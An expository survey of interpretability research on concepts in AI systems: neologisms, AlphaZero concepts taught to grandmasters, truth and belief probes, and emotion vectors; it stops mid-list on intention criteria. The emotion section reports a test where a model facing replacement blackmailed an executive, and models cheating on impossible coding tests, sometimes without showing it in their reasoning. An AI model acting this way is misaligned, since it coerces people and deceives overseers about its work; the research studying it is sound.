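Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent words for machine concepts that no human word names. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to coincide, and argue that reusing a human word encourages researchers to see what they hoped to find. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named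 it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out yet.

The paper considers the objection that existing words are enough because people can always combine them into longer descriptions. It concedes that a description may exist for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. Speakers of a language without the word "house" could still describe houses, but they would have to repeat the description every time and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it shows only that existing vocabulary is inconvenient for describing AI, while the paper's title claims that it is inadequate.

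Neologism learning adds one new word to a model's vocabulary. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Researchers add a new token, put it in prompts such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and pair each prompt with one reply that shows the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding until the prompt makes the first kind of reply more likely. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the new word can only draw on abilities the model already has.

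In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a new word for single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among others, which they first took for a failure. But adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then wrote "Repeat." "Lack" also cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on models but seem unrelated to a human reader. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that "lack" captured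 the clipped tone of the training replies better than asking for a "single-sentence" answer did.

To test this more systematically, they trained new words for seven kinds of reply, such as flattering, wrong or very long ones. They replaced each word with the model's own account of it and measured how much of the original effect remained, on a scale from 0 percent (the model's normal behaviour) to 100 percent (the replies in the training data). The new words averaged 92 percent. The model's first suggested synonym averaged 25 percent and its best one 39 percent. Paragraph-long descriptions, which another model wrote in ordinary English from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, averaged 83 percent. These descriptions did almost as well as the new words, as we would expect if the objection to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim were right.

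Many of the odd synonyms may also be left over from the words whose embeddings training started from. The researchers started from the embedding of "accurate" for three of the words and "single" for the other four. The synonyms for the "short answer" word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, while those for the "flattery" word included "unmatched" and "unique". The starting words don't explain the synonyms' effects, since asking for an "unrivaled" answer did make Gemma more flattering, at 25 percent on the same scale. They also don't obviously explain "lack", for which the researchers say only that training started from a word with little meaning.

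Machine-only synonyms don't appear in every model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B a word for short answers, and it offered the synonyms "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". When they asked about a second word, for answers suited to children, the model sometimes produced invented words such as "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, because none of the replies in the model's training contained it. An unfamiliar word from a model may therefore be a mistake rather than the name of an unfamiliar concept.

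In most of these experiments, people chose the concept first, such as shortness, flattery or error, and were surprised by which words evoked it. An exception is a word that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained on a model's own preferences. They had a Gemma model score its replies, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The model gave an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, and declined to provide unsafe recipes when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Refusals were often among the replies that this model scored lowest, though few people would consider a safety refusal the opposite of a good recipe. The effect on its scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

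### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence for concepts that people had not grasped comes from chess, not from a language model. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that had no human counterpart.

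They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations, so the researchers could contrast the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They then searched for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activation in the preferred line, z⁻ is its activation at the same step of a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. Such a direction represents something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

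Most of these directions were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. The concept passed if this training improved the network more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept a direction if the researchers could rebuild it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

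Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

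| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and point out that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Some networks were trained on random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied such positions, so the results don't show whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

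It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen. Another puzzle for the same concept depended on an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit that the common thread isn't obvious and that their description may miss much of it. Still, the grandmaster who studied the concept solved two of four puzzles afterward, up from none of four before. People can therefore learn a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. It is harder to establish whether there are concepts people can never learn, because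 a teaching experiment can only confirm the ones they manage to learn.

### Searching without a list of concepts

Schut and colleagues could compare many preferred and rejected plans from AlphaZero's self-play. For language models, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when a researcher already knows the concept. In one comparison they review, on 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on activations. But SAEs produce a list of candidate concepts without requiring researchers to specify them first, as they must to train a probe.

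In one example, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. They used the labels as hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did. In another example, a model adding 36 and 59 used a latent for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Few people would have thought to test for that category, although it can be described in a phrase.

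Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher could not have named it in advance. Someone may understand surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks. Their method is good at finding familiar concepts where researchers didn't expect them. It is less suited to finding unfamiliar concepts, because it turns each latent into a description before using it, and a latent that no label fits would probably drop out at that stage. However, the description lets researchers annotate the texts for the concept directly and test the hypothesis without relying on the latent again.

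### Noise or an unnamed concept?

An unlabelled latent may also represent nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents' labels scored about as well as those for trained models. An unlabelled latent therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a concept humans have no word for, since even a good label doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

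A latent may also lack a name because the labelling failed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had a language model write rules for a random sample of latents, and only 26 percent got a rule that passed a test on new tokens. The other 74 percent probably do not all represent concepts beyond human understanding. Some probably respond to several unrelated things, and for others a better description may exist. A regular pattern of firing is also not enough to show that latents represent a concept. In 6 of the 120 pairs of latents that the researchers studied, the tokens on which both fired had no describable pattern, even though some of these pairs fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

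One test that doesn't depend on a label is to intervene and look for a consistent effect, as with "lack". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that strengthening a concept's direction in AlphaZero shifted its moves towards that concept. They checked this with known concepts, because recognising such a shift requires knowing the concept. An effect on behaviour alone is weaker evidence, since a meaningless direction can also disturb a model.

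Teaching is a better test, because memorising noise doesn't help a student with new examples. To adapt it to an unlabelled latent, researchers could show people passages on which the latent fires and passages on which it doesn't, then ask them to sort 20 new ones. Someone who guessed would get 16 or more right less than 1 percent of the time. If people succeeded, the latent would have a recognisable pattern, whether or not anyone could name it. If they failed but a second network learned to sort the passages, the pattern would be real but hard for people to see. If neither could learn it, noise would become the more likely explanation. Success would only show that the latent fires in a pattern, and researchers would still need to intervene on the latent to find out whether the model uses it.

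### Attitudes and their contents

None of these studies looked for the concepts of belief or goal. The near misses are the most relevant findings for those concepts, because a latent labelled "intends" could be one. Suppose a latent fires whenever a text mentions what someone will do next, whether the person has decided to do it, is under orders or is about to trip over a step. The texts that activate it most strongly might all describe plans, and the label "intends" might score well on a balanced sample of texts. But the latent's concept would be closer to "upcoming action", just as the latent for B is closer to "B near the start".

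The words "belief" and "goal" could still apply to a language model whose beliefs or goals involved concepts that no human word names. "Believes" and "wants" name attitudes, while the missing word may be for the content, meaning what someone believes or wants. An experienced chess player can see that an opponent is aiming at something without being able to say what it is. Similarly, Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero's plans as serving intermediate goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, although they struggle to name the concepts behind some of those plans.

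The attitudes themselves could also differ between models and people. For instance, a model might have a state that is partly like believing something and partly like expecting a text to say it. Sorting the passages on which a latent fires would not reveal this, because the passages don't show what attitude, if any, the model takes to their content.

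## What do researchers find when they look inside a model for beliefs?

Suppose a language model reads a story in which Anna believes her red cup is blue. The model may represent Anna's belief, and it may also have its own belief about the cup. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since a historian can describe in detail what Ptolemy believed about the planets without believing any of it. Researchers have looked for both, mostly with probes. To find a model's own beliefs, they look for something in its activations that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. To find its representation of other people's beliefs, they give it short stories whose characters know different things.

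### Four criteria

An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them happens and seeing which the person picks. This doesn't work with a language model, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out, because the model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which would mark a sentence as true or false and help determine what the model writes. They give four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

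- Accuracy: it should be right about most of the things the model could be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: it should give consistent verdicts on logically related sentences, and the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
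- Use: the model should rely on it. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because truth correlates with other properties in any practical set of test statements. Researchers need statements that nobody disputes, and most of these are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. If truth and popular opinion differ on only 10 of 1,000 statements, a probe that tracks popular opinion perfectly will score 99 percent as a truth probe.

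Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer won't accept both that it does and that it doesn't. However, many properties other than truth would also pass this test. For example, a sentence and its negation are never both true in the world of a carefully plotted novel.

Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth the same way across domains, is partly for researchers' convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth separately in each domain would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation that researchers could read in every domain. They also accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation at all.

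### From one truth direction to two

Early truth probes met the first criterion, accuracy, but failed the second, coherence. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but their data contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. A method by Burns and colleagues that looked for coherence instead of accuracy also failed on negated sentences.

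*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes two studies of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark found that large enough models arrange true and false statements along a line, and that moving an activation along it could change whether the model called a statement true. But the direction that best separated true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements, even when both were about cities. Bürger and colleagues then proposed that models have two truth directions, a general one that carries over to new topics and another that depends on whether the statement is negated.

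An example with two numbers shows how this could have misled the early probes. Suppose the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones.

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | False | (−1, −1) | −2 |
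| Rome is not the capital of France | True | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | False | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favor either number, so the probe might add them. If it does, it separates the first two statements perfectly but does no better than chance on the last two. A probe trained on all four kinds of statement would learn to use only the first number.

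Friedman and Duede worry that a second truth direction, used only in a few cases, would make a model's states unlike human beliefs. The example suggests a simpler explanation. The second number gives the truth of the statement without its "not", which anyone judging "Rome is not the capital of France" has to work out first. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, which is consistent with a model judging the parts of a sentence before the whole.

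### Do models meet the criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (July 2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, as the use criterion requires. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, an undemanding version of the view that a belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief.

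The weaker result for coherence matters because the early probes failed on coherence, and a state that changes with a sentence's wording is hard to describe as an attitude to what the sentence means. The result for uniformity is ambiguous, because training a probe on many domains selects for a direction that works in all of them. Finding such a direction shows that the model's activations contain it, but the model could still rely mainly on different directions in different domains.

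Philosophers who accept the same general approach to belief disagree about the evidence from language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy the key conditions for internal representation on several theories of representation. Representationalist folk mentalism holds that to have a belief is to have an internal representation with the right content, and that language models have such representations. Other philosophers find this position attractive but think it is too early to accept it. They argue that neither probes nor interventions have yet revealed the right sort of representations in leading models, and they see their argument as a guide to what interpretability research should look for.

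Whether a representation counts as a belief depends largely on how demanding the use criterion is. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and showed that changing the model's activations changed its answer. This is a narrow kind of use. People rely on the belief that umbrellas keep them dry even when nobody asks them about umbrellas. A representation that influenced only the answers to true-or-false questions would play a much smaller part than a belief does.

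A model can also act on an internal signal of truth that is inaccurate. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers trained probes to predict whether statements were factually correct, then applied them while models were answering questions. The probes could not distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but they were much better at predicting which answers the models would later take back. Steering showed that this link was causal. This fits the ordinary concept of belief, since a person who stands by a wrong answer has a false belief. It is stranger that the same models could contradict these "momentary beliefs" when asked separately to verify the facts.

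### Playing a character

A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, deny it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a role like this changes what the model represents as true. They created 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they compared statements that are false by modern standards but that the persona would have accepted with false statements the persona would not have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changed the model's representation of truth to match his, a probe's truth score should rise for the aether statement but not for the one about the Sun.

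The researchers induced the personas with instructions, with examples in the prompt, or by further training. Ordinary role-play training used 300 questions answered in character. A more thorough method, open character training, trained the model first on replies that followed a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other situations too. In these models, they measured the truth scores of statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

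They put the probe scores on a scale where 0 is a model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The table shows how far each kind of training raised the scores of the relevant falsehoods, and how often the model stood by a false claim when the user asked whether it was sure and said that many experts disagreed.

| Training | Rise in score, Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in score, Qwen 3 8B | Claim defended, Llama | Claim defended, Qwen |
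|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% |

Instructions and examples in the prompt also changed what the models said much more than their representation of truth. In Llama, after ordinary role-play training, falsehoods that a persona would have believed scored 0.43, while true statements it would also have accepted scored 0.86. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, playing Darwin, asserted that the aether exists. When challenged, it largely withdrew the claim while staying in the role, explaining that it was not a physicist. Most role-play therefore resembles acting, and the everyday distinction between saying something and believing it has a measurable counterpart inside the model.

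The probe may respond to plausibility as well as truth, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Statements about the aether and similar subjects scored 0.43 after a rise of 0.05, so they had scored about 0.38 before any role-play training, well above the average falsehood. The comparison with emergent misalignment is also uneven, because the 0.28 rise reported for emergent misalignment comes from the two kinds of statement, out of 13 tested, whose scores rose most. Scores for the neutral kinds barely changed. Emergent misalignment still had a larger effect than character training when both used the same training recipe and amount of data.

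Open character training is the most awkward case. On Llama, it made the model defend the persona's false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment made it defend false claims, but raised their truth scores less than half as much. It also changed the truth direction (the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.40), so the researchers had to train new probes. The new probes showed a drop in the truth scores of modern truths that the persona would have rejected, but the original probe did not. We expect a person who keeps defending a claim and reasons from it to believe it, but this model's behaviour changed more than its representation did, and the measured change in the representation depended on the probe.

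### Keeping track of who knows what

When a story has characters, a model has to represent what they believe as well as what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes an early search for both, using a separate probe for each attention head. Probes on many heads could tell whether a belief was right from the perspective of an "oracle" who knows what is true. From the main character's perspective, probes on most heads did no better than the baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, later found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning but are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Editing a model's activations could also correct its wrong answers about a character.

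Earlier studies found information about characters' beliefs inside models but didn't explain how the models produce it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps for a set of simple stories. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a reference next to a piece of information and another copy at a later token, then matches the two to retrieve the information. A cloakroom ticket works similarly, with one half pinned to the coat and the other kept by the owner to fetch it later. Lookbacks are useful because the model processes the story before it has access to the question.

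Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama 3 70B, the main model in the study, the process has four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model represents each character and object by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, and the cup is the second object.
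2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" carries copies of these references, along with a reference to itself as the second drink.
3. The question brings copies of the references for Carla and the cup to the last token. They match the copies at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from a second story into the first. In the second story, the characters appeared in the opposite order and had different drinks, and the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the last token's activation from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story but not the right answer to either story. This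 makes sense if the activation at those layers represents "first drink" rather than a particular drink. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback. It creates a reference for the sentence about seeing, then uses that reference to retrieve information about Carla when answering a question about Bob. Copying the relevant activations into a story without this sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink that Bob would have seen. The researchers could not establish exactly what the model retrieves, though it seems to be Carla's place in the order of characters.

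In the main stories, a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. A mechanism could therefore answer every question by retrieving the right drink and checking who had access to it, without representing a false belief.

### A colour and two routers

In July 2026, Steele, Wen and Han, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined stories in which belief and reality conflict, such as the one in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. They searched for a small set of directions, called a subspace, through which they could change the model's answer. When they copied only the part of an activation along these directions from one story into another, the answer had to change to the first story's colour.

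Steele and colleagues found that the model stores a colour separately from whether it is believed or real, in a subspace they call a value slot. They had trained this subspace only to change the model's answer about Anna's belief, but it also changed the answer about the real colour, with 87 to 95 percent of its full effect.

The distinction between belief and reality appears at the end of the question, in what researchers call a router. To find it, they took an activation from a second story in which someone believed, for example, that a hat was green. They copied a small part of it into an open-ended prompt about a red cup that Anna believed was blue. The model would normally complete this prompt with "red". If the copied part had contained a colour, the model would have answered "green", but it answered "blue". This worked in every case. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect,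 and swapping the two routers produced at most 28 percent of the normal effect. In the model OLMo 2 7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 96 percent to zero, while removing the reality router from the same place had almost no effect.

The belief in the value slot may be one the story states outright or one the model infers from what the character saw. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed about 99 percent of the time. When the story had already stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer. In models without chat training, a subspace trained on one kind of belief, stated or inferred, could control the other kind with 74 to 97 percent of its usual effect.

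The results held for three families of models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, though the stories used only a few templates. Models with 3 billion parameters could not do the task reliably.

### Does this organisation support the concept of belief?

The model fills its value slot from a character's perceptions or from a direct statement, much as perception and testimony produce beliefs on Lewis's account. The belief router also worked when the question used "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes", at least in the one model tested. A model that separates what Anna believes from what is true, in the same way for several verbs, has something close to the ordinary concept. These experiments didn't test the link from belief and desire to action, for example by asking what Anna would do if she wanted a blue cup.

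The model keeps the colour in one place and selects whose view to report in another, only when a question requires it. It doesn't seem to store Anna's belief as a single item. A search of a dictionary for a latent meaning "Anna believes that the cup is blue" might therefore find nothing, even though the model answers every question about Anna correctly. This doesn't count against the concept of belief, which doesn't specify how a mind stores beliefs. That sentence about Anna also has separate parts for the person, the attitude and the content.

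Related work by Steele and colleagues poses a stronger challenge. They found the same arrangement for fiction, imagined alternatives and other times, with a router that these contexts share. The model's own category may therefore be broader than belief, something like "what holds in a given context", which would include what is true in a painting or was true last year. Belief would be a special case that people single out. Nested beliefs complicate this account, because when the question was what Anna thinks Ben thinks, they found the same value slot but a different router. Each of these results comes from a single model.

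These findings concern how the model represents other people's beliefs. In these experiments, "reality" is what the story states as fact, and the model will output that the cup is red although there is no cup. So the reality router doesn't show what the model itself believes, just as a reader can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found are beliefs.

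### What a probe cannot show

Probes can find information that plays no part in the mechanism under study. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the colour words in the stories, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in nearly every layer. But the value slot, the part of these activations that controlled the answer, worked the same way for believed and real colours. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show that the model tags each colour as believed or real and reads the tag to answer.

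The person who labels the training data also chooses the concept a probe is trained to detect. If the labels are "true" and "false", the probe finds the closest approximation it can to that division, whether or not the model divides statements that way. Friedman and Duede warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto the model, and that labels such as "widely believed by experts" might fit nearly as well. They also argue that current probes cannot distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it as a basis for action.

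Researchers can rule out some alternative explanations of what a probe detects by testing cases that fit one concept but not the other. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which is evidence that the truth probe was not simply detecting what the persona would say. But such a test compares only concepts researchers have already thought of. If the model uses a broader category than belief, a probe for belief can't reveal it, because its labels don't distinguish the two.

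Methods that intervene on a model usually start from a chosen concept too, but their results can go beyond it. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to control answers about belief, and it also controlled answers about reality, though the training didn't require this. That result is evidence about how the model organises belief and reality, which no score for detecting belief could have provided.

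## What do researchers find when they look for goals, intentions and emotions?

Marta left her meeting because of a desire as well as a belief. Researchers have looked for desires, intentions and emotions inside language models less often than for beliefs, and their most detailed results concern emotions.

### 171 emotion words

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

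The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards. If mₑ is the average for one emotion and m is the average across all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

vₑ = mₑ − m

Subtracting m removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral conversations. This gave them one direction per emotion, and they could measure how strongly any activation pointed along it. They chose the emotion names before finding the directions, whereas researchers name SAE latents after finding them.

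The vectors responded to the right passages in other documents, and they tracked more than individual words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to 8,000, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

To test whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair, in both orders. They used the 4,032 answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the rating used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and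 those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (correlation −0.74).

These correlations might only show that pleasant activities have pleasant descriptions, so the researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They steered the model with an emotion vector while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, the model would choose an activity over an equally rated one about 77 percent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15 percent of the time after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector closely tracked its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The vectors therefore influence the model's choices, though they might do so by changing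 how an activity appears to the model rather than what the model prefers.

Steering also affected behaviour that matters for safety. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 percent of the time with it strongly increased. In one of these cases, the model cheated with no sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

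The results fit the specific emotion words better than they fit a simple contrast between good and bad moods. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased it, but strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything. A shorter account of the study, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), argues that calling the model "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern that affects behaviour. The everyday word "desperate", at least, helped researchers find a direction that influences the model roughly as the word would lead us to expect.

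The existence of the vectors is much weaker evidence than their effects. The procedure gives a vector for any word that people can write stories about. Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't mean to give emotion concepts a special status, and they expect models to represent hunger and physical soreness too. The procedure also doesn't show that the model divides emotions the way the 171 words do. If the model had a single broad state covering both desperation and haste, stories about desperate characters would still produce a vector labelled "desperate".

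### Emotions that do not last

The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current token and the text about to follow. They don't track a lasting mood, such as the sadness a person still feels when reading a cheerful sentence just after terrible news. In eight test conversations, the vectors' activity during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, but only 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message.

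The vectors aren't tied to a particular character either. When Sofroniew and colleagues built new vectors from dialogues, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Each set was much the same whether the speaker was the user or the Assistant, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. In a transcript of the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair private, and again when the Assistant decided to blackmail the executive.

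The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, using dialogues in which the character expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for random guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

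A language model may not need such a state, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens. It could recover a character's emotion when it becomes relevant, much as it retrieves which drink Carla put in the cup. When a text mentioned a calm friend and then referred to her again, the activation of the "calm" vector at the second reference was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that models can, to some extent, recall their own earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they have read.

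The ordinary concept of fear therefore fits these findings only in part. The "afraid" vector responds to danger, as fear does, but we also think of fear as belonging to someone and lasting for a while. In the model, whose fear it is and how long it lasts seem to depend on what attention retrieves from the text, not on the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues add that their methods could have missed a persistent state, particularly one that doesn't lie along a single direction.

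### Planning a rhyme

An intention has to last at least from the decision to the act. The philosopher Iwan Williams, one of the authors of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, investigated whether anything in a language model comes close to one. Friedman and Duede set out the five criteria that Williams used:

- Directive function: the state's job is to make the world match its content.
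- Distance in time: it can concern something that is still some way off.
- Abstraction: many different outcomes can satisfy it, as many purchases can satisfy an intention to buy a present.
- Commitment: it is fairly stable, fits with other intentions and settles the question of what to do.
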